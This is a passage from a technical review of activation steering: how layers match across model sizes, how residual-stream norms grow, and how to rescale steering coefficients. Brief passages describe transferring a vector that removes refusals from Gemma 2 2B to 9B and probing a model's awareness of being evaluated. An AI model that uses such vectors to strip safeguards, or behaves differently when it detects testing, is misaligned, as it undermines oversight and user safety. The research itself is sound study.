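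Even so, the match between Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B was uneven. The early layers corresponded almost one to one, but many middle layers of the 70B model matched only a few in the 7B model. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs about 15 to 20 layers to parse its input. The Llama steering results don't fit this suggestion, because a fixed start that long would leave the best layer numbers nearly the same in the 8B and 70B models.

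The pattern also depends on the text. The base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B have similar activations at all depths on web text, but their late layers differ when the input is instructions. People mostly steer chat models that are following instructions, so a match on web text is weaker evidence about the late layers they would use.

Small models trained on synthetic data allow a cleaner test, because researchers know what the models have to compute. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares transformers of different depths trained on the same synthetic data. Their layers showed the same progression, stretched over the available depth, but only above a minimum depth. Shallower models made worse predictions. A small model with too few layers for some behaviour therefore doesn't complete the computation that a larger model would spread over more layers.

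### One concept can move when the whole stream doesn't

All these comparisons use the whole activation, but a steering vector is a single direction in it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) followed one concept through 11 models: whether a text describes a test of the model or its real use. It used a linear probe, which scores an activation by how far it points along a chosen direction. In Qwen2.5, the probe worked best at a relative depth of 0.96 in the 1.5B model and 0.02 in the 14B model. Csordás and colleagues matched the layers of these same two sizes along the diagonal.

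Both results can be true, because the error of a linear map depends mostly on the large components of the activation, and one concept can be a tiny part of the activation. But the position of the peak is also unreliable, since Manek's probes were only moderately accurate and a nearly flat accuracy curve can peak almost anywhere. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probe accuracy for concepts such as truthfulness changed little from three eighths of the depth upward. Manek didn't steer the models, so the shift may not predict where a vector for this concept would work.

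### Carrying a steering vector through an affine map

If two layers hold the same information in different coordinates, a steering vector from the small model should still work after translation into the large one. The translation is an affine map, a matrix A plus a constant vector p:

h_large ≈ A·h_small + p

Researchers fit the translation x ↦ Ax + p on activations from ordinary text. When the steering vector is a difference of means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, p cancels and the translated vector is (Aμ₊ + p) − (Aμ₋ + p) = Av.

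Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted such a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens. Their formula for the translated vector keeps p, which the cancellation makes unnecessary. They used 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts to build a vector in the 2B model that removes refusals. They then translated it to the 9B model and had GPT-4.1 judge the steered answers. The translated vector had the same effect as one built in the 9B model, although each point on their curves averages only 15 answers.

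They also tested 13 traits with multiple-choice questions, comparing the 9B model's preferences under the translated vector with its preferences under its own vector. The correlations ranged from 0.73 for myopic reward to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching. The refusal test is better evidence, because these correlations overstate how well the method works. The same model answering the same questions twice would give correlated preferences even if neither vector had any effect.

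The experiment is an odd test of layer matching. Bello and colleagues write that they paired layers at similar relative depths, but their training settings list layer 20 for both models, which is 0.77 of the depth in the 26-layer 2B model and 0.48 in the 42-layer 9B model. For the refusal test, they had first searched each model for layers where steering worked.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same two models and the same starting layer but mapped it to layer 33, the layer whose activations correlated with it most. Layer 33 is 0.79 of the way through the model and close to layer 32.3, which the conversion rule gives. Their vectors were meant to make the model answer in another language. With a vector transferred from the smaller model, 83% of responses were in German, against 85% with the 9B model's own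 vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Transfer failed for most of the less common languages. For French, the transferred vector did far better than the 9B model's own (69% against 9%), which suggests that some of the 9B model's own vectors were poor.

In the two pairs of smaller models, the best match came earlier than the relative-depth rule predicts. Layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small matched layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, where the rule predicts layer 12. Layer 3 of 6 in the smallest Pythia matched layer 4 of 12 in the next size, where the rule predicts layer 6. Both differences are in the same direction as the drift in Llama 3.

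One study mapped layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model, and the other mapped it to layer 33. Steering worked at both, at least for some behaviours. An affine map can work well enough for steering even between layers that don't correspond, so successful steering doesn't identify the matching layer. A better test would translate one vector into many layers of the larger model and compare the effects. Vitenko, whose mapped direction worked in Qwen3 models up to 235 billion parameters, did this on a small scale in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, and layer 18 was too weak. The relative-depth rule gives layer 26, in the middle of the good range, but a rule that was off by a tenth of the depth would have looked just as successful.

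### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

Even a perfect match of activations would show only that two layers contain the same information. Steering also requires later layers that respond to the added vector.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested both reading and steering in three models that take text, audio and images. At each layer, they trained a probe to recognise emotions, then added an emotion vector whose norm was 0.12 times that of the residual stream.

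| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

When Wang and colleagues steered the Qwen model at layer 27, a vector for joy did no better than a random vector, because layer 27 is the last layer and no later layers could process the change. At layer 18, the effect was about seven times as large. The paper's headline figure of 26 times compares layer 27 with steering at four layers at once. The word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23, which suggests that steering works best shortly before the model settles on its words.

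They then converted the four Qwen layers to the other two models by relative depth and kept the same relative strength. The joy score rose by 0.55 in Qwen and 0.42 in Phi-4, but by only 0.02 in MiniCPM. One of the four MiniCPM layers was 18, next to that model's best single layer, so a bad choice of layer is unlikely to explain the small gain.

Later layers can also undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because its probes worked well there, but the effect of steering at that layer alone faded within a few layers and didn't change behaviour. The effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output.

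This makes the number of remaining layers important. Eighteen layers follow layer 13 of a 32-layer model, and 46 follow layer 33 of an 80-layer one. If the larger model has only stretched the computation, those 46 layers do about the same work as the 18, and the best relative depth should hold. If a vector needs a fixed number of layers to take effect, it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues propose that the steering effect is proportional to

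(probe accuracy − θ) × (layers remaining − τ)

where θ is a minimum accuracy, τ is a minimum number of remaining layers, and the effect is zero if either bracket is negative. With θ and τ fitted to each model, the formula found the best layer exactly in Qwen, missed by one layer in Phi-4 and missed by nine in MiniCPM.

To see what this implies for size, suppose that probe accuracy passes θ at a relative depth x and then rises in a straight line. The product is largest at

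ℓ/L = (1 + x)/2 − τ/(2L)

If the minimum number of remaining layers, τ, grows in proportion to the total number of layers, L, the best relative depth stays the same. If τ stays at 14, the value fitted to Phi-4, going from 32 to 80 layers increases the best relative depth by 0.13. In Llama 3, the best relative depth decreased by 0.11, which a fixed τ can't explain.

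## How does the length of the residual stream grow with depth and width?

In most trained language models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, typically by a factor of 1.5 to 5 over the layers that researchers have measured. In theory, it should also grow with the model's width d, in proportion to √d. Neither pattern is regular enough to predict the norm in a particular model. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B have almost the same width, yet the published norms in their late layers are about 900 and 75, respectively.

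### Three ways for the stream to grow

Each layer adds an output, u, to the stream. Writing f for the attention and feed-forward parts together,

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ), where u(ℓ) = f(norm(h(ℓ)))

The length of the sum follows from the law of cosines:

‖h(ℓ+1)‖² = ‖h(ℓ)‖² + 2‖h(ℓ)‖‖u(ℓ)‖cos θ + ‖u(ℓ)‖²

Here θ is the angle between the layer's output and the stream. The stream's growth therefore depends on how long the outputs are and how closely they align with it.

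Suppose every output has the same length, c, and is perpendicular to the stream. The middle term vanishes, and the squared norm rises by c² at each layer:

‖h(ℓ)‖ = √(‖h(0)‖² + ℓc²)

If the layers' outputs are unrelated, the norm should grow like the square root of depth, because two random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular. Four times as many layers would then roughly double the norm. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, give the simplest version, in which the starting vector and every output have length 1 and the norm after ℓ outputs is √(1 + ℓ). *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reaches the same result by showing that the variance of the coordinates grows in proportion to the number of layers. When the d coordinates of a vector h average zero, their variance is ‖h‖²/d, so linear growth in variance means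 square-root growth in the norm.

If the outputs have constant length but point along the stream, their lengths simply add up:

‖h(ℓ)‖ = ‖h(0)‖ + ℓc

Even a slight alignment eventually makes the stream's length grow linearly with depth. With cos θ = 0.1, the middle term exceeds the last one once the stream is more than five times as long as a single output. As the stream gets longer, its growth approaches 0.1c per layer.

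In the third case, the outputs lengthen along with the stream. If each layer's output is k times as long as the stream, the norm grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of √(1 + k²) per layer when the outputs are perpendicular to the stream and 1 + k when they are aligned with it.

GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, is the best-known example of exponential growth. The norm of its residual stream rises by about 4.5% per layer, but only from about layer 5 to layer 41, where it grows by a factor of 4.9. The same rate over all 48 layers would give a factor of 8.3. To produce 4.5% growth, a layer's output would have to be 30% as long as the stream if it were perpendicular to it, but only 4.5% as long if it were perfectly aligned.

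Exponential growth is surprising because each layer reads only the normalized stream, so it can't write a longer output just because the stream is longer. The weights of later layers must produce longer outputs from inputs of the same size. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow with layer number at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The feed-forward networks also write longer outputs in later layers when given random vectors of a fixed size, at least from layer 30 to layer 43.

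A plausible reason is that normalization makes old information hard to delete. To cancel a vector already in the stream, a layer would have to write its exact negative, but the layer's normalized input doesn't contain that vector's length. The layer can more easily outweigh the old information by writing new information at a slightly greater length. This remains a hypothesis, and in some models the norm falls over part of the depth, so layers must be able to cancel old information to some extent.

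The gains in RMSNorm can also lengthen outputs. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 models from nine families and found that these gains grow with depth, most clearly in the norm before the feed-forward network. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow the same rising path. Larger gains scale up the feed-forward network's input, which can lengthen its output. This doesn't establish how much of the stream's growth comes from the gains, because the weights after them can amplify or shrink the result.

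### What happens in trained models

The square-root law describes a model before training. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 0.4, 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters and recorded their activations on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. At all three sizes, the variance in the standard design rose roughly linearly with depth at the start of training and exponentially by the end. People steer trained models, so the square-root law probably underestimates how much the norm grows between two layers.

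Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, tracked the variance of the residual stream while training a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters. The variance stayed fairly stable in the early layers but climbed in the later ones after about 2,000 steps, reaching 175 in the last layer, which corresponds to a typical coordinate size of about 13. Developers often multiply some of the initial weights by 1/√(2L), where L is the number of layers, to keep deep models stable, but this did not prevent the growth.

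Whether the growth is truly exponential is less clear. The abstract of the paper says so, but the proof only places the variance between linear and exponential growth. It uses a product of factors, one per layer, which amounts to the following rule if the unknown constants are set to 1:

σ²(ℓ+1) = σ²(ℓ)·(1 + 1/σ(ℓ))

where σ² is the variance. The right-hand side is σ² + σ, which is almost exactly (σ + ½)². So σ rises by about half a unit per layer, and the norm, which is proportional to σ, grows linearly. Under this reading, the theory describes aligned outputs of constant length better than it describes exponential growth.

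The angles between layers also suggest that layer outputs grow more slowly than the stream. Sun and colleagues found that later layers turn the stream less in DeepSeek 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 13B, and that its direction hardly changes in the last third of Llama 2 13B. Every layer would turn the stream equally far if the outputs were all the same fraction of the stream's length and met it at the same angle, so later outputs either are shorter relative to the stream or point more closely along it.

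How fast the stream grows probably depends largely on how well the layers' outputs align. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tracked models during training and found that the variance of the stream grew substantially with depth, while the variance of the attention and feed-forward outputs grew only moderately. Outputs of nearly constant length can still produce fast growth if they reinforce each other. Csordás and colleagues' finding about Llama 3.1 70B fits this too. Layers in its second half mostly strengthen what is already in the stream, while layers in its first half mostly erase it, which should slow or even reverse the growth. The stream can therefore follow different growth laws at different depths of the same model.

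Figliolia and Millidge tested a design that removes the part of each output that points along the stream and controls the length of what remains. In an 18-layer model, the stream's norm was about 120 times smaller than in an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. They changed both the direction and the length of the outputs, so the result doesn't separate the two causes, but it shows that the norm depends strongly on the model's design, even when its size stays the same.

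For released models, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the residual stream norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B over the layers it analysed. The first two factors are nearly equal, although GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and Qwen3-8B-Base has 8.2 billion. Gemma's much smaller factor is preliminary evidence that model family matters more than size.

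### Growth with width

The norm can be written as

‖h‖ = √d · s

where s is the root mean square of the coordinates, a measure of their typical size. If s stays the same, going from 4,096 coordinates to 8,192 multiplies the norm by √2, which is the factor of 1.41 between Llama 2 7B and 70B.

The assumption that s stays the same comes from the theory behind maximal update parametrization, a scheme for training networks of different widths. Each coordinate of a layer's output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and a wider layer has more inputs. The scheme sets the initial weights and learning rates so that these sums stay about the same size as width increases, both at the start and during training. Every layer's output then has a length proportional to √d, and so does the stream.

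This property depends on the training recipe, so a model trained in another way may not have it. The basic theory also holds the number of layers fixed as the width grows. Developers usually increase both, so s can still change because of the extra layers.

Testing the √d law requires measuring the norm on the same text, at the same relative depth, in several sizes of one model family. Published figures don't quite provide this. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) covers seven models with widths from 2,304 to 8,192, but it reports how much the norm varies between prompts as a fraction of the average norm, not the average itself. That fraction fell roughly as 1/√d, which agrees with the statistics of vectors with many coordinates, but it would look the same if the average norm doubled or halved. Wu and colleagues report the ratio of the steering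 vector's length to the stream's length across Qwen3 sizes, but a change in either length can change that ratio.

Width explains very little of the difference in residual stream length between model families. Vitenko measured a norm of about 900 in Qwen3-1.7B, which is 2,048 wide, so a typical coordinate is about 20. Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 wide and has a norm of 75, so a typical coordinate is only about 1.6. The √d law predicts that Gemma's stream should be 6% longer than Qwen's, but it is about one-twelfth as long. The two norms come from different researchers, different texts and somewhat different relative depths (0.71 for Qwen and 0.85 for Gemma). Those differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 12, especially as the Gemma layer is the later one.

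The table combines depth and width to show how uncertain a prediction would be within one model family. The predictions go from layer 13 of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates to the same relative depth in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 coordinates. They leave out the length of the starting vector and assume that s changes only because of depth.

| How the stream grows | Change in norm from depth | Change from depth and width |
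|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular outputs of constant length | × 1.58 | × 2.24 |
| Aligned outputs of constant length | × 2.50 | × 3.54 |
| 4.5% per layer in both models | × 2.36 | × 3.34 |
| Same total growth, spread over more layers | × 1.00 | × 1.41 |

The last row shows what happens if a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. Liu and colleagues' measurements of Pythia support this, but they measure how far each layer turns the stream, so they don't capture output that points along the stream and only lengthens it. The norm could therefore be 1.4 to 3.5 times as large in the larger model, and a steering vector of fixed length would lose between 29% and 72% of its relative strength.

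### Extra normalization and the jump in Gemma 2

Some families normalize each output as well as each input. Google's Gemma 2 uses this design, which Kim and colleagues call Peri-LN:

h ← h + RMSNorm(f(RMSNorm(h)))

If the gains of the outer RMSNorm were all 1, every output would have length √d, so the residual stream's norm could rise by at most √d with each output and could not grow exponentially. In the models that Kim and colleagues trained, the variance grew much more evenly with this design than with the standard one.

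But the gains are learned, so training can move them away from 1. Figliolia and Millidge point out that developers usually exempt them from weight decay, the penalty that discourages large weights, which lets later layers write much longer outputs. In some of Gemma 3's normalization layers, the average gain reaches about 300, while the averages in Llama 3 lie between 0 and 1. So normalizing the outputs changes how the stream grows but does not fix its length.

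In Gemma 2 2B, the norm rises sharply near the end. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, out of 26 layers. The norm grows by a factor of 2.5 in two layers, or 58% per layer, compared with 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. Two layers add four outputs, two from attention and two from feed-forward networks. With gains of 1, each output would have length 48, and four perpendicular outputs would raise the norm from 75 to only 122. The real outputs must therefore be longer than 48 or partly aligned.

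The rise is also larger than the factor of 1.5 that *Intrinsic Structure* found for the same model. *Intrinsic Structure* may have measured only layers before the jump, or the two measurements may have averaged over different tokens. Either way, extrapolating the growth rate from the middle layers of this model would badly underestimate the norm near its end.

Khan and colleagues came across the jump while steering the model towards refusal. Their vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of directions called features, many with a recognisable meaning. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tried the same grid of coefficients, from 0 to 20, at every layer.

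| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 0.77 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 of 26 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 of 26 | 0.92 | Excluded, because the text became incoherent |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 0.48 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 of 42 | 0.86 | 46% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at layer 24 to the longer stream, which they say made the fixed grid apply about 2.5 times more force. But their steering rule is h + αv, so a longer stream makes the same coefficient weaker. If v has length 1, a coefficient of 20 gives a relative strength of 0.27 at layer 22 and 0.11 at layer 24. Their code would apply more force at layer 24 if it also multiplied α by the stream's norm, but then the added vector would lengthen in proportion to the stream, and the relative strength would be the same at both layers.

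The collapse therefore probably has another cause. Almost no layers remain after layer 24 to counteract a disturbance, which could make the text break down at a lower relative strength.

In the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, the grid was instead too weak at layer 36, where nearly half of the features needed a coefficient above its maximum. A longer residual stream would have this effect, and so would having fewer later layers for the vector to act through. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without the norms at layers 20 and 36. The experiment does show that a grid of coefficients that works at one layer can be too strong or too weak a few layers later.

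### When a few coordinates or tokens dominate the norm

The √d law is based on the size of a typical coordinate, so it fails if a few coordinates are enormous. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found "massive activations" more than 3,000 times larger than the average. A stream with 4,096 coordinates of size 1 has a norm of 64, and changing one of them to 3,000 raises the norm to about 3,001. Doubling the width by adding more coordinates of size 1 then increases the norm by only about 0.02%, while the √d law predicts 41%.

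These coordinates hardly change from one input to the next, as Guda notes, so they can make up most of the norm while carrying little information about the text. Two models can therefore have very different norms even though most of their coordinates are about the same size. A table of norms doesn't reveal this, but looking at the largest few coordinates, or recalculating the norm without them, is enough to check.

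The first token also distorts averages, because in many models its stream is far longer than those of later tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports an 11-fold spike at the first position in layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. If the first token's norm is 11 times that of every other token, including it raises the average by 50% in a 20-token prompt and by 1% in a 1,000-token one. The model's stream would then seem longer on short prompts, even if the other tokens' norms were the same.

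The spike was large enough to change one of the paper's results. Gemma 3 12B was the only one of 16 models above a reference value on the paper's measure of effective depth. Rescaling every token to the same length moved it below that value, along with the rest. The growth rate for GPT-2 XL excludes the first position for the same reason. A steering method that acts only on generated tokens does not change the first token, so an average that includes the first token gives the wrong norm for calculating η.

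The norm also varies among ordinary tokens. Guda found that it varied by only 2.3 to 3.6% across 40 prompts, averaged over the layers of each model, but those prompts all asked for a one-word answer. On a wider range of texts, the variation is typically 10 to 15% in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, and the norms in Gemma models are much less uniform. The low range is suitable for steering a narrow set of similar prompts, and the higher figures are more realistic for open conversation.

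Figliolia and Millidge argue that because normalization removes each token's norm from a layer's input, the layer can only learn to write outputs of a length that suits the average token. The same output then turns a short stream too far and a long one not far enough. A steering vector of fixed length has the same effect. If one token's stream is 15% shorter than average and another's is 15% longer, the vector is 35% stronger relative to the first stream than to the second.

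## How should the coefficient change with the norm, and does normalizing it end per-model tuning?

The coefficient on a steering vector of fixed length should grow in proportion to the norm of the residual stream. If the norm doubles, the coefficient must also double to turn the stream by the same angle. Normalizing the coefficient, or expressing it as a fraction of the stream's norm, can correct very large mismatches between models, but models still need some tuning. Vitenko used normalized coefficients in four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and the tuned values still ranged from 0.75 to 1.5.

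### Why the next layer responds to relative strength

The next layer normalizes the stream before doing anything else with it. To see what survives that step, write ĥ and v̂ for h and v scaled to length 1. For a positive α, the steered stream is

h + αv = ‖h‖ · (ĥ + ηv̂)

where η = α‖v‖/‖h‖ is the relative strength. RMSNorm cancels the factor ‖h‖:

RMSNorm(h + αv) = g ⊙ √d · (ĥ + ηv̂)/‖ĥ + ηv̂‖

The lengths of h and v now matter only through their ratio.

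The angle by which steering turns the stream is

arctan(η sin φ / (1 + η cos φ))

where φ is the angle between h and v. At right angles, this reduces to arctan(η). With η = 0.20, a vector 60 degrees away from the stream turns it by 8.9 degrees, compared with 11.3 degrees for a perpendicular one. So a stream that already points partly towards the behaviour turns somewhat less.

Suppose a user steers a small model with a unit vector and α = 8, at a layer where the stream's norm is 40. The relative strength η is 8/40 = 0.20, and if the vector is perpendicular to the stream, adding it turns the stream by 11 degrees. At the matching layer of a larger model, the norm is 90, so the same coefficient gives η = 8/90 ≈ 0.09 and turns the stream by only 5 degrees. To match the small model's relative strength, the user needs α = 0.20 × 90 = 18.

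The mistake can also happen when moving to a smaller model. A user who tuned α = 18 on the larger model and copied it to the smaller one would get η = 0.45 and turn the stream by 24 degrees.

Writing h′ and v′ for the stream and the vector in the new model, the coefficient that keeps η constant is

α′ = α · (‖h′‖/‖h‖) · (‖v‖/‖v′‖)

The last factor is 1 when both vectors have length 1.

### Why a raw difference of means partly corrects itself

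Many users don't normalize the difference of means, so its length changes from model to model. Suppose every activation in the larger model were 2.25 times as long as its counterpart in the smaller one. The averages μ₊ and μ₋, and the difference between them, would then also be 2.25 times as long, so the old coefficient would give the same η without correction.

In real models, the gap may not grow as fast as the stream's norm. Part of the stream is the same for both sets of examples, including the few very large coordinates that hardly change between inputs. This shared part increases the norm of h but cancels out of μ₊ − μ₋.

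Suppose the gap in the illustrative example grows from 8 to 12 while the norm grows from 40 to 90. With a coefficient of 1 on the raw difference, η drops from 0.20 to 0.13, and the user has to raise the coefficient to 1.5 to restore it. A unit vector's coefficient would need a larger increase, by a factor of 2.25. To find the right coefficient for the raw difference, the user has to measure both the gap and the norm. If the gap grew faster than the norm, that coefficient would have to fall.

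The gap also depends on the examples. Building the new vector from more strongly contrasting text will probably make it longer, so a coefficient of 1 will push harder for reasons unrelated to model size.

### What happens to the vector in later layers

Matching η makes the intervention equally large at the layer where it is applied. Later layers then increase the stream's norm, so the added vector's share of it shrinks. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, a vector that no later layer changes keeps 43% of its original share after 19 layers (1/1.045¹⁹) and 12% after 48 (1/1.045⁴⁸).

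Those are roughly the numbers of layers left after a relative depth of 0.41 in a 32-layer model and an 80-layer one. Starting from η = 0.20, the vector's share at the end would be 0.087 in the smaller model and 0.024 in the larger one. To match the smaller model's final share, the user would have to start the larger model at η = 0.72, which would turn the stream by 36 degrees at the steering layer. A turn that large could easily damage the text before dilution reduces the vector's share.

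A deeper model avoids this extra dilution if its stream doesn't grow by a larger factor overall. If the stream's norm grows by about 1.8% per layer, it increases by a factor of 2.3 over 48 layers, the same as over 19 layers at 4.5%, and the vector again keeps 43% of its original share.

Extra depth also doesn't shrink the steering vector's final share of the residual stream if the norm grows like the square root of the layer number, or linearly from near zero. A vector added at layer ℓ of L then keeps √(ℓ/L) or ℓ/L of its initial share, which depends only on relative depth. At a relative depth of 0.41, it keeps 64% or 41%, respectively. Extra depth is therefore a problem mainly when the norm grows exponentially at a rate that doesn't fall in deeper models.

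Even then, dilution is a weak reason to raise η. The model's own outputs at layer 13 also shrink as a share of the stream, yet the model still works. Later layers can also respond to the altered stream in ways that carry the behaviour forward, especially if those layers mostly strengthen what is already in it, as in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

### Normalizing by layer, by token or by width

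There are two common ways to put the norm into the steering rule. One uses r, the average norm of the stream at the steering layer, which the user measures once on sample text:

h′ = h + ηr·v̂

Raj used this rule, with η = 0.20, to compare layers. The other rule, which Vitenko used, takes the norm of each token's own stream:

h′ = h + η‖h‖·v̂

Scaling by the layer average gives every token a vector of the same length, so shorter streams turn further. At η = 0.20, if the vector is perpendicular to the stream, a stream 15% shorter than average turns by 13.2 degrees and one 15% longer by 9.9 degrees. With the per-token rule, both turn by 11.3 degrees.

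The per-token rule needs no sample text and adjusts when the typical norm changes during a conversation. But the first token's stream can be much longer than the others, as at one layer of Gemma 3 12B, where it is 11 times as long. The rule then adds a vector 11 times as long at that token, which can affect later tokens through attention. VERS avoids this by steering only tokens that the model generates.

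With the layer average, the added vector never changes, so the user can store it in the model as a fixed offset and run the model with ordinary software. The choice between the two rules matters little when moving settings between models, because norms usually vary much less between the ordinary tokens of one model than they can between two models.

A third rule also divides by the square root of the width:

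h′ = h + c·(r/√d)·v̂

The stream's component along a random direction typically has size r/√d, so c is meant to measure the added vector against the stream's ordinary variation. Since η equals c/√d, holding c constant makes the relative strength fall as models get wider.

The table applies four rules to the illustrative example. Each starts from α = 8 on a unit vector in the smaller model, where the norm is 40, the width is 4,096 and the raw difference of means has length 8. In the larger model, the norm is 90, the width is 8,192 and the raw difference has length 12.

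| What the user holds constant | Length of the added vector in the larger model | η | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the added vector | 8 | 0.09 | 5° |
| Coefficient on the raw difference of means | 12 | 0.13 | 8° |
| Multiple of r/√d | 12.7 | 0.14 | 8° |
| Fraction of the norm | 18 | 0.20 | 11° |

The argument for the √d rule fits steering poorly because it assumes a random direction, and activations usually vary more along a difference of means than along most directions. Vitenko's tuned strengths provide a rough check. The tuned strength for Qwen3-1.7B was 1.0. From that value, the rule predicts an η of 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, which is twice as wide, and 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same width. The tuned strength was 0.75 for both. The rule is about right for the 8B model and too high for the 30B one, which is little reason to prefer it to a constant η.

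### Evidence that a common scale is enough

The best case for normalization comes from very different models with widely mismatched raw coefficients. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) steered four small models towards medical, financial and legal text. They scored each sparse autoencoder feature by how much more strongly it activates on text about the topic than on general text. They then added α times that score to the feature's activation and converted the result back into the residual stream.

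Their rule sets the strength from the typical size of an active feature:

α(new) = α(reference) · z̄(new)/z̄(reference)

Here z̄ is the mean of the nonzero feature activations on sample text. It is related to the norm of the stream but is not the same quantity. An autoencoder rebuilds the stream from its active features, so a larger norm generally requires larger activations or more active features.

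The reference model was GPT-2 small, with α = 5 and a mean activation of 1.792. The mean activation in Gemma 3 1B is about 280, so a coefficient of 5 is nearly three times a typical activation in GPT-2 but less than 2% of one in Gemma. When Joshi and colleagues used α = 5 to steer Gemma towards finance, it wrote an ordinary story about driving to a funeral. The rule gives α = 792 for Gemma.

The calibrated strengths were compared with the best strengths found by a search on each model. The gain is the increase in similarity between the model's text and real text on the topic.

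| Model | Best α from the search | Calibrated α | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 | 5.0 | 93% |
| Pythia 70M | 5 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 500 | 792 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 17.6 | over 99% |

The lowest figure, 93%, isn't evidence for or against the rule, because GPT-2's two strengths are identical. The gap probably comes from random variation between runs. In the two Gemma models, which are more informative, the calibrated strength was 58% too high in one and 41% too low in the other, yet the gain hardly changed. A rule that gets within a factor of two is good enough for this score, even when the right coefficients differ by a factor of 100.

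The score, though, rises with words from the topic, whether or not the text makes sense. One of GPT-2's steered financial texts begins with a string of currency names and amounts. Joshi and colleagues report that the strengths with the highest scores also made the text much less fluent, so a strength could be far too high for practical use and still score well in this comparison. The largest model tested has 2.6 billion parameters, and the comparison doesn't include two sizes from the same generation of any model family.

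A second result looks like evidence that larger models respond to the same coefficient. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which tool a model calls, for instance from a weather service to a web search. For each tool, they averaged the activations on two or three requests that need it. To switch tools, they added α times the difference between the two tools' averages. They did this once, at the last layer, on the last token of the prompt, just before the model wrote the tool's name.

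They tried six strengths on 20 pairs of tools in each model. The table shows how often the model switched.

| Model | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5% | 30% | 45% | 85% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5% | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
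| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the switching rate reached 50% at an α between 0.50 and 0.61 in all eight chat-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the smaller models needed a higher α.

The coefficient multiplies the raw difference, so α = 1 moves the activation by the full distance between the two tools' averages. If a request starts near the average for its own tool, α = 0.5 moves it about halfway to the other. A model that picked the tool with the nearest average would then switch at about 0.5, whatever its norm, width or depth, and the measured values are close to that. This supports using a difference of means without normalizing it when the aim is to move from one clear alternative to another, but it doesn't show that these models respond to the same η.

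The experiment also can't show when steering becomes too strong. The edit is made at the last layer, so it affects only the first token of the answer, and the model writes the rest from an unaltered prompt. All eight of the larger models still switched every time at α = 3. A user who steers every token at a middle layer can't expect the model to tolerate strong steering as well.

### One direction in four sizes of Qwen3

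VERS is a more demanding test because Vitenko steered long answers from four sizes of one model family and recorded both the effect and the damage. Vitenko built the direction N, which discourages re-checking, in Qwen3-1.7B and mapped it into the other three models.

Vitenko fitted each map on activations from about 46,700 tokens and rescaled the mapped direction to length 1. During generation, Vitenko added α‖h‖ times this unit vector at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. Rescaling removes any length the map introduces, so α is the relative strength η in every model.

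Vitenko then tuned α separately for each larger model on 400 development questions, mostly school-level word problems. A value qualified if accuracy fell by no more than 1 percentage point and the share of answers that hit the token limit no more than doubled. Of the values that qualified, Vitenko chose the one whose token saving was closest to the 1.7B model's 48.8%. The tuned values were therefore chosen to match the small model's token saving, and each model might do better on some other measure at a different value.

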